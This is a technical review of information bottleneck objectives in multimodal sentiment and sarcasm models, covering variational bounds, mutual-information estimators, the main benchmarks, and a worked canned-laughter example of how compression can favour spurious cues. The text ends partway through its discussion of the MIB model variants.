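# Information bottleneck objectives in multimodal fusion: what they discard and whether they reduce reliance on spurious cues

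## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and multimodal fusion

Multimodal fusion combines several kinds of input, or modalities, into one representation from which a model makes a prediction. The modalities here are text, audio and video, and the predictions are mostly about people on camera, such as whether a speaker likes a film, is angry or is being sarcastic. An information bottleneck is a training objective for an intermediate representation in such a model. It rewards information about the label and penalises information about the input, so that the representation ideally keeps what the prediction needs and little else. Since about 2020, researchers have added such objectives to fusion models for sentiment, emotion and sarcasm recognition.

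In the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, Sheldon says, "Darn. If you weren't busy, I'd ask you to join us." The words alone read as polite regret. *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika et al., 2019) includes the clip in a dataset of sitcom lines that a model must label sarcastic or not. A classifier given only the transcript got the label wrong, while one given the transcript and the video got it right. Besides facial expressions, the video shows the set, the clothes, the lighting and which actor is speaking, and the soundtracks of such shows include canned laughter. Most of this is irrelevant to the label, but a model may use some of it as a spurious cue.

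### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of a label Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If half the clips are sarcastic and half are not, H(Y) is one bit.

Mutual information, I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose a crude tone detector agrees with the label on nine clips in ten, whichever the label. Its output reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the label.

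Conditional mutual information, I(A;Y|C), is the information A adds about Y when C is already known. It can be smaller or larger than I(A;Y). Suppose the words alone settle whether a clip is sarcastic, and so does the face alone. Then I(words;Y) is one bit, but I(words;Y|face) is zero because the face already provides that bit. Information that every modality has is redundant. Now suppose instead that a clip is sarcastic exactly when words and tone disagree, with cheerful words in a flat voice or the reverse, and that all four combinations are equally common. Then I(words;Y) is zero because the words alone carry no information about the label, but I(words;Y|tone) is one bit. Information that exists only in the combination is synergistic, and information that only one modality has is unique. Real sarcasm mixes all three. Castro and colleagues describe a clip in which an indifferent voice and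 face undercut a compliment, but they also warn that sarcasm need not involve conflicting modalities.

### The original objective

Lossy compression requires specifying which losses matter, and usually nobody knows. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second variable. A transcript of speech, for example, has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave. If the second variable is the transcript, the speaker's identity can be discarded, but if it is the speaker's identity, most of the words can be. In a fusion model, the second variable is the label in the training data, so anything that predicts that label counts as relevant, even if the association is accidental.

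With X for the input, Z for the representation and Y for the label, Tishby and colleagues minimise

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y).

At β = 0 every input gets the same code, and as β grows the codes become arbitrarily detailed. The solution gives two inputs similar codes when they imply similar label probabilities, however different they look otherwise.

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) moved the multiplier to the other term. It maximises I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z), so a large β means heavy compression. The two forms describe the same trade-off, but one β is the reciprocal of the other, which makes papers easy to misread. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists both conventions. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) keeps the older one, so a weight of 1,000 there corresponds to 0.001 in the 2016 notation. Below, β is always the compression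 weight, the multiplier on I(X;Z).

Papers on fusion often promise a "minimal sufficient" representation. Z is sufficient if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that it has everything the input has to offer about the label. It cannot have more, because the encoder computes Z from X alone. A plain copy of the input is sufficient, which is why sufficiency alone is not much of a goal. Z is minimal if, among sufficient representations, it has the smallest I(X;Z). The quantity splits neatly:

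I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The last term is the superfluous information, which Z retains from the input but which does not help predict the label. For example, suppose a representation stores a one-bit label and which of four sets the scene takes place on, where the sets are equally common and unrelated to the label. Then I(X;Z) is three bits, one predictive and two superfluous. A minimal representation drops the two superfluous bits. But the penalty applies to all of I(X;Z), so enough compression removes the predictive bit as well. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in representation learning, adds that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. The bottleneck objective instead trades off compression against prediction.

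### A version that a neural network can train on

The algorithm of Tishby and colleagues needs the full joint distribution of inputs and labels over finite sets. Exact solutions also exist when the inputs and labels are jointly Gaussian. Sitcom video meets neither condition. Alemi and colleagues avoid both requirements by replacing the two mutual information terms with bounds that a network can compute.

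For an input x, their encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each of K latent dimensions, and the representation z is drawn at random from that Gaussian. This noise is essential. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, that I(X;Z) can be infinite for a deterministic encoder with continuous outputs, and an infinite term can't be usefully penalised.

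A random draw would normally block training, since gradients cannot pass through it. The reparameterisation trick writes the draw as

z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal N(0,1).

All the randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on the network's weights, and gradients flow through μ and σ as usual.

For the prediction term, start from I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Computing H(Y|Z) would take the true probability of each label given z, and that means averaging over every input that could have produced z. Alemi and colleagues put a second network, the decoder q(y|z), in its place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, is never negative, so the substitute can only lower the average log-probability:

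I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z).

H(Y) depends only on the data, and the other term is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss, so ordinary classifier training raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). For example, with two balanced classes and an average loss of 0.6 bits, the representation carries at least 0.4 bits about the label. When the target is a sentiment score rather than a class, a Gaussian decoder turns the same term into a squared error.

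The compression term needs a bound from the other side. I(X;Z) is the average of log p(z|x)/p(z), where p(z) is the overall distribution of representations, and p(z) again means averaging over all inputs. Alemi and colleagues substitute a fixed standard normal r(z). Then

I(X;Z) = average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) − KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≤ average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The right-hand side is a ceiling on I(X;Z), and for Gaussians it has a simple formula. The complete loss for one clip is

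−log q(y|z) + β·KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

For one latent dimension, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the term is zero and z is noise that carries no information about the clip. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. A narrower distribution with a mean further from zero, μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, gives 3.81 nats, or 5.49 bits. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving means towards zero or increasing the variance towards 1, and either change makes clips harder to tell apart.

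The KL term is only an upper bound on I(X;Z), so it can overstate how much Z retains about X. Suppose the encoder uses one dimension to store whether a clip is sarcastic, with μ = 1 for sarcastic clips, μ = −1 for the rest, and σ = 0.5 for both. The penalty is 1.18 bits per clip, yet Z cannot hold more than one bit about X, because there are only two codes. The excess is KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)), the mismatch between the two-peaked distribution of Z and the standard normal r(z). A falling KL term may therefore mean that Z fits the standard normal better, with no loss of information. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) calls the standard-normal assumption unduly strong and the resulting estimate highly biased. The KL term is still safe to use as a penalty, since I(X;Z) can never exceed it.

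Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With β = 0.001 the error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for a comparable deterministic network, though they did not claim that the bottleneck was the best regulariser available. Telling ten digits apart takes at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but performance was best where the bound on I(X;Z), the information retained about the input, was roughly 10 to 100 bits. Some of that excess may come from looseness in the bound, but it is still hard to call these representations minimal. Error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01 and the retained information fell below 3.3 bits. "Minimal sufficient" is therefore best read as what the loss pushes towards, which training is not guaranteed to reach.

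### Why a lower bound makes a poor penalty

The KL upper bound can be used because the encoder's distribution p(z|x) is known exactly. But when a designer wants to limit the information that, say, an audio representation shares with a text representation, neither has a known distribution given the other, so a neural estimator is needed.

The two dominant estimators of mutual information both use lower bounds. *MINE* (2018) trains a scoring network, or critic, to separate true pairs from shuffled ones. InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), trains a critic to pick the true partner out of a group of candidates. Maximising a lower bound is sound because the true mutual information must be at least as high as the bound, but minimising one does not ensure that the mutual information falls, since the bound can drop just because the critic gets worse.

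Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) show in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that an InfoNCE estimate can never exceed log K, where K is the number of samples in the batch. With 32 samples, the limit is five bits. If two representations share 20 bits, estimates of five bits and zero are both valid lower bounds, so reducing the estimate from five to zero need not remove any shared information. MINE's estimates from finite samples are neither an upper nor a lower bound. Wen and colleagues conclude that lowering either estimate does not, in general, guarantee that the dependence between the two representations has shrunk. A designer can retrain the critic at every step to keep the lower bound close to the true value, but how well the penalty works then depends on how good the critic is.

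CLUB, the estimator of Cheng and colleagues, bounds mutual information from above. It takes the average of log p(b|a) over true pairs and subtracts the same average over shuffled pairs. When p(b|a) is known, the difference is an upper bound, with equality only if a and b are independent. Between two modalities p(b|a) is not known, so a network has to approximate it, and Cheng and colleagues note that the bound is then no longer guaranteed. It still holds if the network's approximation of the joint distribution is closer to the true joint distribution than to the distribution in which a and b are independent. It is reasonable to hope that good training achieves this, but that is not a proof.

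### Bottlenecks without an information penalty

Many fusion models with "bottleneck" in their name have no information bottleneck term in their loss. Nagrani, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion*, built a transformer (a network whose parts exchange information by weighted attention) in which information can pass between sound and image only through a small number of shared latent vectors. This makes the network condense what each modality passes on. It also reduces computation, and the model set new best results on several audio-visual classification benchmarks. *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) applies the idea to speech recognition from sound and lip movements.

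Attention bottlenecks limit the number of vectors, and this limit is part of the architecture. The objective has no term that estimates I(X;Z) and no β to trade it against prediction, and a few continuous vectors can in principle hold a great deal of information. Mai, Zeng and Hu (2022), in *Multimodal Information Bottleneck*, make the same distinction about an earlier image-to-speech model with nearly the same name as theirs. Results for attention bottlenecks are evidence about narrow channels, but only weak evidence about what an information penalty discards.

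### The benchmarks and their metrics

Four datasets carry most of the evidence on sentiment and sarcasm.

| Dataset | Clips | Training / validation / test | Label | Usual metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 2,199 | 1,284 / 229 / 686 | sentiment, −3 to +3 | Acc2, Acc7, F1, MAE, correlation |
| CMU-MOSEI | 22,856 | 16,326 / 1,871 / 4,659 | sentiment, −3 to +3 | Acc2, Acc7, F1, MAE, correlation |
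| MUStARD | 690 | five folds of 138, or all *Friends* clips as the test set | sarcastic or not | weighted F1, accuracy |
| MUStARD++ | 1,202 | five folds of about 240 | sarcastic or not | weighted F1, accuracy |

CMU-MOSI collects opinions from YouTube video blogs. Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues (2016), in *MOSI*, cut 93 videos by 89 speakers into segments of about four seconds and twelve words, and averaged five online workers' ratings for each. To show why words may not be enough, they give the example "this movie was different", which becomes negative once the viewer sees the speaker frown. Bagher Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild*, introduced CMU-MOSEI, which also has emotion labels. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware and Causality-Disentangled Framework for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that CMU-MOSEI has 1,000 speakers, 250 topics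 and 22,856 clips. That clip count matches the split that models train on, but *PSA-MF* (2025) gives 23,453, which is also in use.

Acc7 is accuracy after rounding the predicted score to one of the seven integers from −3 to +3. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average distance between predicted and annotated scores, so lower is better. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores vary together. Acc2 is accuracy in classifying scores as positive or negative, and F1 combines precision and recall on the same task.

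*I²-KAN* (2026) and *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) exclude neutral clips from Acc2 and F1, while *Möbius Interaction Filtering* (2026) counts them as positive. This difference affects only 30 test clips on CMU-MOSI. On CMU-MOSEI it affects 1,025 of 4,659, more than a fifth of the test set, so Acc2 figures computed under different rules are not comparable there.

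Small test sets also make accuracy estimates noisy. At 85% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.4 percentage points on CMU-MOSI's 686 clips and about 0.5 on CMU-MOSEI. It is nearly 4 points on a single MUStARD fold, where models reach about 70%. Models tested on the same clips share part of that noise, but a one-point gain on CMU-MOSI from a single run is still weak evidence that a model is better.

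Text dominates in the sentiment datasets. Citing earlier studies, Mai and colleagues say that language is always the strongest modality in sentiment and emotion recognition, while voice and face are auxiliary and often noisy. A bottleneck penalty that removes most of the audio and video information may therefore have almost no effect on benchmark scores, so a good score does not show that the penalty removed information selectively.

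Sarcasm looks like a better test, and MUStARD is the usual dataset for it. Castro and colleagues annotated 6,365 clips, found 345 sarcastic ones, and added an equal number of non-sarcastic ones. In *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm*, Ray, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extended the set to 1,202 clips, again half sarcastic, as MUStARD++. They also sorted the sarcastic clips by type. In 178 of the 601 (29.6%), the sarcasm is in the voice or face and not in the words, and more than half of the 601 need the preceding dialogue. Audio and video still added less than one would expect in their experiments. With the dialogue context included and no speaker identity as input, text alone reached a weighted F1 of 69.2, and all three modalities together reached 69.6.

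How the data are split matters more than the choice of modality. Castro and colleagues used two protocols, and *MuVaC* (2026) still follows both. Random five-fold cross-validation puts the same characters in training and test. The harder, speaker-independent protocol trains on the other shows and tests on *Friends*, whose characters are all new to the model. (Ray and colleagues use "speaker-independent" to mean only that the model receives no speaker label, so their numbers are not comparable.) Under random folds, video was the best single modality, with a weighted F-score of 67.4 against 64.6 for both text and audio. On *Friends*, video dropped to 53.6, close to the 50.4 of random guessing, while audio fell only to 62.7. Castro and colleagues suspect that the visual features, which came from an object-recognition network, let the model recognise the characters. Dorothy of *The Golden Girls*,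 for example, is sarcastic in every one of her clips, so recognising her would be enough to label them correctly.

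## What compression keeps and discards when a cue is spurious

An information bottleneck would do little to stop a model from recognising Dorothy, because keeping her identity raises I(Z;Y), which the objective rewards. Whether the penalty on I(X;Z) outweighs that reward depends on how many bits the cue takes to store and how much it improves prediction.

### Predictive and superfluous information

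The identity I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) holds whenever the encoder computes Z from X alone. The chain rule of mutual information expands what Z carries about X and Y together in either order:

I(Z;X,Y) = I(X;Z) + I(Z;Y|X)

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

Given X, Z varies only because of the encoder's random noise, which is independent of the label Y. So I(Z;Y|X) = 0, and the identity follows.

The method is attractive because compression can remove some superfluous information without making predictions worse. In *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) expect the resulting representation to be more robust because it retains less irrelevant detail from the input.

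A shortcut that predicts the training label counts towards I(Z;Y), the information the bottleneck tries to keep, and the training data don't show which associations will hold elsewhere. In *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier multimodal bottlenecks may capture dataset biases because they maximise information about the label "without discrimination". In their own model, the bottleneck only filters noise out of each modality, and other components deal with shortcuts.

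### A worked example with canned laughter

Suppose half of all sitcom clips are sarcastic and a model receives two yes-or-no cues. A genuine sign of sarcasm in the text agrees with the label on 80% of clips, and canned laughter agrees with it on 95%. Given the label, the two cues err independently. The example is artificial, but Wen and colleagues mention canned laughter among the cues that models exploit in real sarcasm data.

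Each cue's two values are equally likely, so each cue has an entropy of 1 bit. The text cue matches the label on 80% of clips. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the text cue carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the label. Laughter matches the label on 95% of clips and carries 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits. The cues match each other on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of clips, and a 77/23 split has an entropy of 0.778 bits, so storing both takes 1.778 bits. Subtracting the 0.722 and 0.286 bits of noise leaves 0.770 bits about the label.

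| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z\|Y) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if laughter becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and laughter | 1.778 | 0.770 | 1.008 | 95% | 50% |
| Laughter only | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 95% | 50% |
| Text only | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 80% | 80% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With compression weight β, keeping both cues scores 0.770 − 1.778β and keeping laughter alone scores 0.714 − β. Adding the text cue to laughter gains 0.056 bits of predictive information but takes 0.778 more bits of storage, so it raises the score only when β is below 0.056/0.778, or about 0.072. Between 0.072 and 0.714, the best encoder keeps only laughter, and above 0.714 it keeps nothing. Keeping text alone is never best, because text takes the same one bit as laughter and predicts less.

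These thresholds apply to encoders that keep or drop whole cues. A noisy encoder can blur the text cue gradually, but it still loses it before it loses the laughter cue. The probability of sarcasm is 98.7% when both cues point to it, 82.6% when only laughter does, 17.4% when only the text does and 1.3% when neither does. Merging clips with the closest probabilities loses the least information about sarcasm, so the encoder merges the two kinds of clip that have laughter and the two that don't.

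Suppose the test clips come from a show where laughter is unrelated to sarcasm. The laughter-only model scores 50%. So does the model with both cues, because laughter gives odds of 19 to 1 and the text only 4 to 1, so the model follows the laughter whenever they disagree. The model with both cues already relied on laughter, but compression made the failure worse in two ways. It raised the average test loss from 1.67 to 2.20 bits per clip, against 1 bit for a model that always answers 50%. It also removed the text cue, so a developer could no longer recover 80% accuracy by retraining the classifier on a few clips without laughter, as they could with the representation that keeps both cues.

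Alemi and colleagues got their low error rate on digits with a β of 0.001, far below the threshold of 0.072. A weight that small would leave both cues in place here, so it would neither strengthen nor weaken the shortcut.

A tempting repair is to penalise only the superfluous part, I(X;Z|Y). *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) proposes this on the grounds that a strong penalty on all of I(X;Z) may suppress useful features along with nuisances. But substituting the identity into the objective gives

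I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z) = (1 − β)·[I(Z;Y) − (β/(1 − β))·I(X;Z|Y)].

For β below 1, the two penalties have the same optimal representations at different weights. At β of 1 or more, an empty representation is already optimal. The variational bounds can still behave differently in training, but both exact objectives discard the text cue before laughter. Text is now discarded at a weight of 0.078 instead of 0.072. The superfluous part of a cue is its disagreement with the label, which is smaller for laughter than for text, so this penalty also favours the shortcut.

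### Which spurious information compression removes

The expectation that minimal representations generalise better has a proof behind it. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how neurons might encode probabilities, gives a strong version: a code that is both minimal and sufficient must be invariant to all nuisance variation. A nuisance N is something that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the colour of the sofa on set. N and Y reach Z only through X, so I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(X;Z). Because N and Y are independent, I(Z;Y,N) is also at least I(Z;Y) + I(Z;N). Putting the two together,

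I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y).

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) credits a bound of this kind to Achille and Soatto. The less superfluous information Z contains, the less it can contain about the sofa. But the proof assumes the nuisance is independent of the label, which canned laughter is not. In the worked example, even the exact minimal sufficient representation keeps all the information about the laughter, because the four combinations of cues each give a different label probability and a sufficient representation has to distinguish them.

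The effect of compression depends on what kind of irrelevant information a model has picked up. Background noise is the easy case because storing it uses bits without improving prediction, so any positive β favours dropping it.

Compression partly succeeds at removing accidental correlations in a small sample. In five-fold cross-validation on MUStARD, a model trains on 552 clips. A yes-or-no feature unrelated to sarcasm will agree with the label on 50% of them, give or take about two percentage points. Among a thousand such independent features, the one most correlated with the label by chance will agree or disagree with it on about 57% of clips. That feature provides 0.014 bits of apparent information about the label per bit stored, so, considered on its own, discarding it improves the objective once β exceeds 0.014.

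This penalty does not prevent memorisation. A network that memorises the label of every training clip and writes it into Z stores one bit per clip and gains one bit of prediction on the training set. Its score is 1 − β, better than any row of the table. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) describes cases where I(X;Z) is small and Z still overfits wrong labels. Its method drops the I(X;Z) term and relies on a clean held-out set instead. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), an apparent compression under label noise coincided with a 4.5-fold rise in excess risk, the error above the best achievable. The same paper cites Achille and Soatto's suggestion of limiting what the network's weights store about the training set. That quantity differs from I(X;Z), and a bottleneck on the representation does not control it.

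Stable shortcuts are hard for compression to remove. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by selective sampling, and reserves "shortcut" for a spurious correlation that a model actually uses. Dorothy's perfect record looks like a product of sampling, whereas laughter accompanies jokes because sitcoms are made that way. The distinction matters for data collection, but I(Z;Y) is high in both cases. More clips from the same shows would not help, because the compression penalty and the prediction reward are both averages per clip, so their balance stays the same as the dataset grows.

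Compression can, however, remove a weak shortcut. Suppose the laughter is replaced by a spurious cue that agrees with the label on 55% of clips. Adding this cue to the text cue provides 0.0046 more bits about the label but requires keeping 0.997 more bits about the input, so any β between about 0.005 and 0.278 keeps the text and drops the spurious cue. Dropping a single such cue changes no decisions, since the text already outweighs it. But seven independent cues of that strength, all pointing the same way, would outweigh the text, so dropping them protects the model if their correlation with the label reverses at test.

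The penalty tends to fall more heavily on cues with many possible values. Storing which of 64 equally common characters is speaking takes six bits. If the speaker's identity adds 0.05 bits to what the other cues provide, an encoder that stores it in full should drop it once β exceeds about 0.008. The real threshold is probably higher, because the encoder could store only whether the character is usually sarcastic, which takes at most one bit and keeps much of the predictive value.

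A bottleneck's penalty on a cue is different from the difficulty of learning that cue, which Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) study in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat a trained network as the shortest description of its training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model, counted once, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions, counted for every example. With few examples, a simple shortcut wins because it takes few bits to describe. As the number of examples grows, a complex but reliable feature saves enough correction bits to make up for its longer description. If the complex feature is a spurious cue, the network therefore ignores it when data are limited and learns it when data are plentiful.

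They tested this on images of digits with three cues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns that the network would have to memorise. With watermarks present, networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the dataset grew. Across configurations, the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch between cues correlated at 0.976 with the size at which networks switched. This is good evidence that compression in some sense governs which shortcuts networks learn, but it isn't evidence about I(X;Z), which ignores how hard a cue is to compute. For example, subtle irony is harder to detect than laughter, but each takes at most one bit if the encoder stores only whether it is present.

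### When the genuine cues are enough

The outcome in the laughter example depends on laughter adding information about the label even when the text cue is known. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) show how important this condition is in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call genuine features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known, and partially informative otherwise.

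In the simplest fully informative case, the input has two bits. The genuine bit determines the label exactly, and the spurious bit matches the genuine bit with probability p > 0.5. At p = 0.9, a representation that keeps both contains 1.47 bits of information. Keeping either alone takes one bit, but only the genuine bit gives zero error, so it is the smallest representation that predicts the label perfectly.

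Minimizing training error doesn't require a classifier to ignore the spurious bit, since many classifiers that put some weight on it also make no training errors. In this example, gradient descent does converge to a classifier that ignores the bit, but slowly. With p = 0.9 and a suitable penalty, the spurious weight falls to 0.1% of the genuine weight by a time when it would still be at least 9% without the penalty.

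For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues prove that a bottleneck solves the fully informative case where ordinary training fails. Among other conditions, the theorem requires the genuine features at test time to stay within the range covered by the training data, and without that, no algorithm can be guaranteed to work. In the partially informative case, which they analyse for linear regression, the bottleneck alone fails. Requiring one predictor to be optimal in every training environment does work, but it needs data from several environments.

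In their counterexample for classification, the label depends on whether two genuine bits differ, with some noise, and a single spurious bit tracks the label more closely than the genuine pair does. The genuine bits together have higher entropy than the spurious bit, so the bottleneck selects the spurious one. Sarcasm that depends on a clash between words and tone has the same structure. If the 80% cue in the laughter example is such a clash, and a separate encoder for each modality must pass on its own bit before fusion, the genuine cue still adds 0.056 bits of predictive information beyond what laughter provides, but it takes 1.778 bits of storage instead of 0.778. The encoders should drop it once β exceeds 0.032, less than half the earlier threshold. A single encoder that saw both modalities could store just the clash and avoid the extra storage.

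Experiments on small synthetic problems matched the theory's predictions. With three training environments, the bottleneck cut test error from 0.42 to 0.00 on a fully informative problem. On a partially informative problem, the error was close to chance both without the bottleneck (0.48) and with it (0.49). These experiments penalized the variance of the classifier's output, as a stand-in for its entropy, rather than the KL term that fusion models generally use.

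Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets are fully informative, because people label an image by looking at the object and ignore the background. This argument is less convincing for sarcasm. A classifier receives the genuine cues through extracted features, which support an accuracy of only about 70% on MUStARD. Much of what the annotators noticed is either missing from those features or present in a form the model can't use, so laughter can add a lot of information about the label. The laugh track may also have influenced the labels of annotators who heard it. Sarcasm recognition is therefore probably a partially informative problem, where a bottleneck alone is not guaranteed to work.

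### What trained networks discard

Any method that removes a stable shortcut has to give up some performance on the training data. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) prove a version of this in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*. If the relation between inputs and labels differs between training and test, a model that matches the training relation perfectly must make errors at test, so a better representation has to lose some information that was predictive in training. But losing information doesn't guarantee a better representation, and can produce a worse one. They measure the mismatch between training and test by how much the label reveals, given the representation, about which of the two sets an example comes from. In the laughter example, with equal shares of training and test clips, this mismatch is zero for text alone and 0.15 bits for both cues, and dropping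 the text to leave only laughter raises it to 0.21 bits.

They also trained networks on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label much better in training than at test. Because colour and digit are discrete, they could optimise the exact bottleneck objective and compare it with the variational version that networks use. The two followed different paths as compression increased. Whether the network lost colour, digit or handwriting style depended on the architecture. Counting bits, as in the laughter example, therefore isn't enough to predict what a real fusion model will drop. A model that pairs a large pretrained text encoder with small audio and video encoders is already strongly biased towards keeping some information before any penalty applies.

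Practice can depart far from the exact objective. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) simulated a target with a few stable causes and a large block of spurious proxies, whose relation to those causes changed sign at test. A bottleneck restricted to the causes reached an R² of 0.82 at test, while one over all the variables reached −15.89, far worse than always predicting the average. Javidian attributes this failure to the tight bottleneck favouring the dominant directions among the proxies.

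But the paper's own theorem implies that the exact solution gives the proxies no weight, because they add no information about the target once its causes are known. A bottleneck ought to succeed on a fully informative problem like this one. The failure most likely came from estimation with finite data or from the numerical procedure, not from the objective itself. The guarantee about the exact optimum did not hold for the model that Javidian trained.

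## Constraints on each modality and on the fused representation

In 2022, Mai and colleagues adapted the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues to sentiment and emotion recognition. Their Multimodal Information Bottleneck (MIB) has three versions. Early-fusion MIB (E-MIB) compresses the fused representation, late-fusion MIB (L-MIB) compresses each modality before fusion, and complete MIB (C-MIB) does both. The names can be confusing because "early fusion" usually means concatenating input features and "late fusion" usually means combining separate predictions.

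An elaborate fusion step produces a large, redundant vector, which makes overfitting more likely and can hide useful evidence from a single modality. E-MIB is designed to address this redundancy. The audio and video features are also noisy and may degrade whatever they are fused with, which L-MIB is designed to address.

### Compressing after fusion

E-MIB keeps the objective of Alemi and colleagues, I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z), but X is now the fused vector. For each clip, three networks first turn the sequences of text, audio and video features into one vector each. A fusion step combines these into X, by default simply by concatenating them. The model then draws Z from a Gaussian computed from X, and a decoder predicts the sentiment score ŷ from Z. The loss for the clip is

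|y − ŷ| + β·KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

For emotion labels, cross-entropy replaces the absolute error. X is a processed version of the raw clip, and Z depends on the clip only through X, so penalising I(X;Z) also limits what Z retains about the clip.

The absolute error comes from a decoder with a Laplace distribution of fixed width. One nat of KL therefore adds as much to the loss as β points of sentiment error. At the default β of 0.001, 1,000 nats add as much as a one-point error on the scale from −3 to +3.

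Because E-MIB applies its penalty after fusion, it can remove redundancy across modalities. If the words, voice and face each determine a binary label, Z needs to store that bit only once. If sarcasm depends entirely on whether the words and tone clash, Z can store this as a single bit, which the exact objective keeps for any β below 1.

The penalty on the fused representation Z does not directly constrain the three single-modality vectors, although its gradient reaches the networks that produce them. This matters little with concatenation, because the modalities don't mix until the bottleneck. But tensor fusion multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so noise in a single video feature spreads across many products with text features. The bottleneck then has to remove the noise after the features have been mixed, which may be harder than removing it at its source.

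### Compressing each modality before fusion

L-MIB moves the bottleneck forward. With m running over text, audio and video, it maximises

I(Z;Y) + Σₘ [I(Zₘ;Y) − β·I(Xₘ;Zₘ)].

Each modality's vector Xₘ now gets its own mean and variance, from which the model samples a compressed Zₘ. A separate decoder for each Zₘ predicts the label from that modality alone. The model then fuses the three Zₘ into Z and makes the final prediction from Z. The loss therefore adds up four prediction errors and three KL terms, one for each Zₘ, with no KL penalty on the fused Z.

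The KL terms also pull all three modalities towards the same standard normal distribution, which Mai and colleagues count as a benefit because it should make the vectors easier to combine. Any gain from this would not come from discarding irrelevant information.

The extra prediction errors change which information the representations keep. When words and tone predict the label only in combination, keeping either one does not reduce the error of its own decoder. Only the fused prediction benefits, and it needs both. L-MIB therefore stores two bits to gain one bit about the label, and minimising the exact objective discards both once β exceeds 0.5. A β of 0.001 is far below that threshold, but training can still fail to keep the cue, because each half is useless until the model has kept the other. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that penalising each modality separately may lose complementary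 information, and suggest that choosing β well alleviates this to some extent.

Redundant information has the opposite fate. If all three modalities settle the label, each decoder rewards its own copy, and L-MIB keeps three.

L-MIB also rewards a spurious cue twice if the cue predicts the label on its own, once through its modality's own decoder and once through the fused prediction. Suppose, in the canned-laughter example, that the genuine cue is in the text and the laughter is in the audio. Storing the laughter then takes one bit and yields 1.43 bits of reward, so L-MIB would keep it even at β = 1. L-MIB also keeps the text cue until β reaches 0.334, whereas E-MIB drops it once β exceeds 0.072, because in L-MIB the cue yields 0.278 bits through its own decoder plus the 0.056 it adds to the fused prediction. The fused prediction would still follow the laughter, but the model would retain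 a text decoder that is right 80% of the time.

### Compressing twice

C-MIB applies both penalties:

I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z) + Σₘ [I(Zₘ;Y) − β·I(Xₘ;Zₘ)].

Here X is the fusion of the already compressed Zₘ, and a second bottleneck turns X into Z. The loss has four prediction errors and four KL terms that share one β. The extra components add only 619,049 parameters to a model of about 109 million, most of which are in BERT, the pretrained language model that processes the text.

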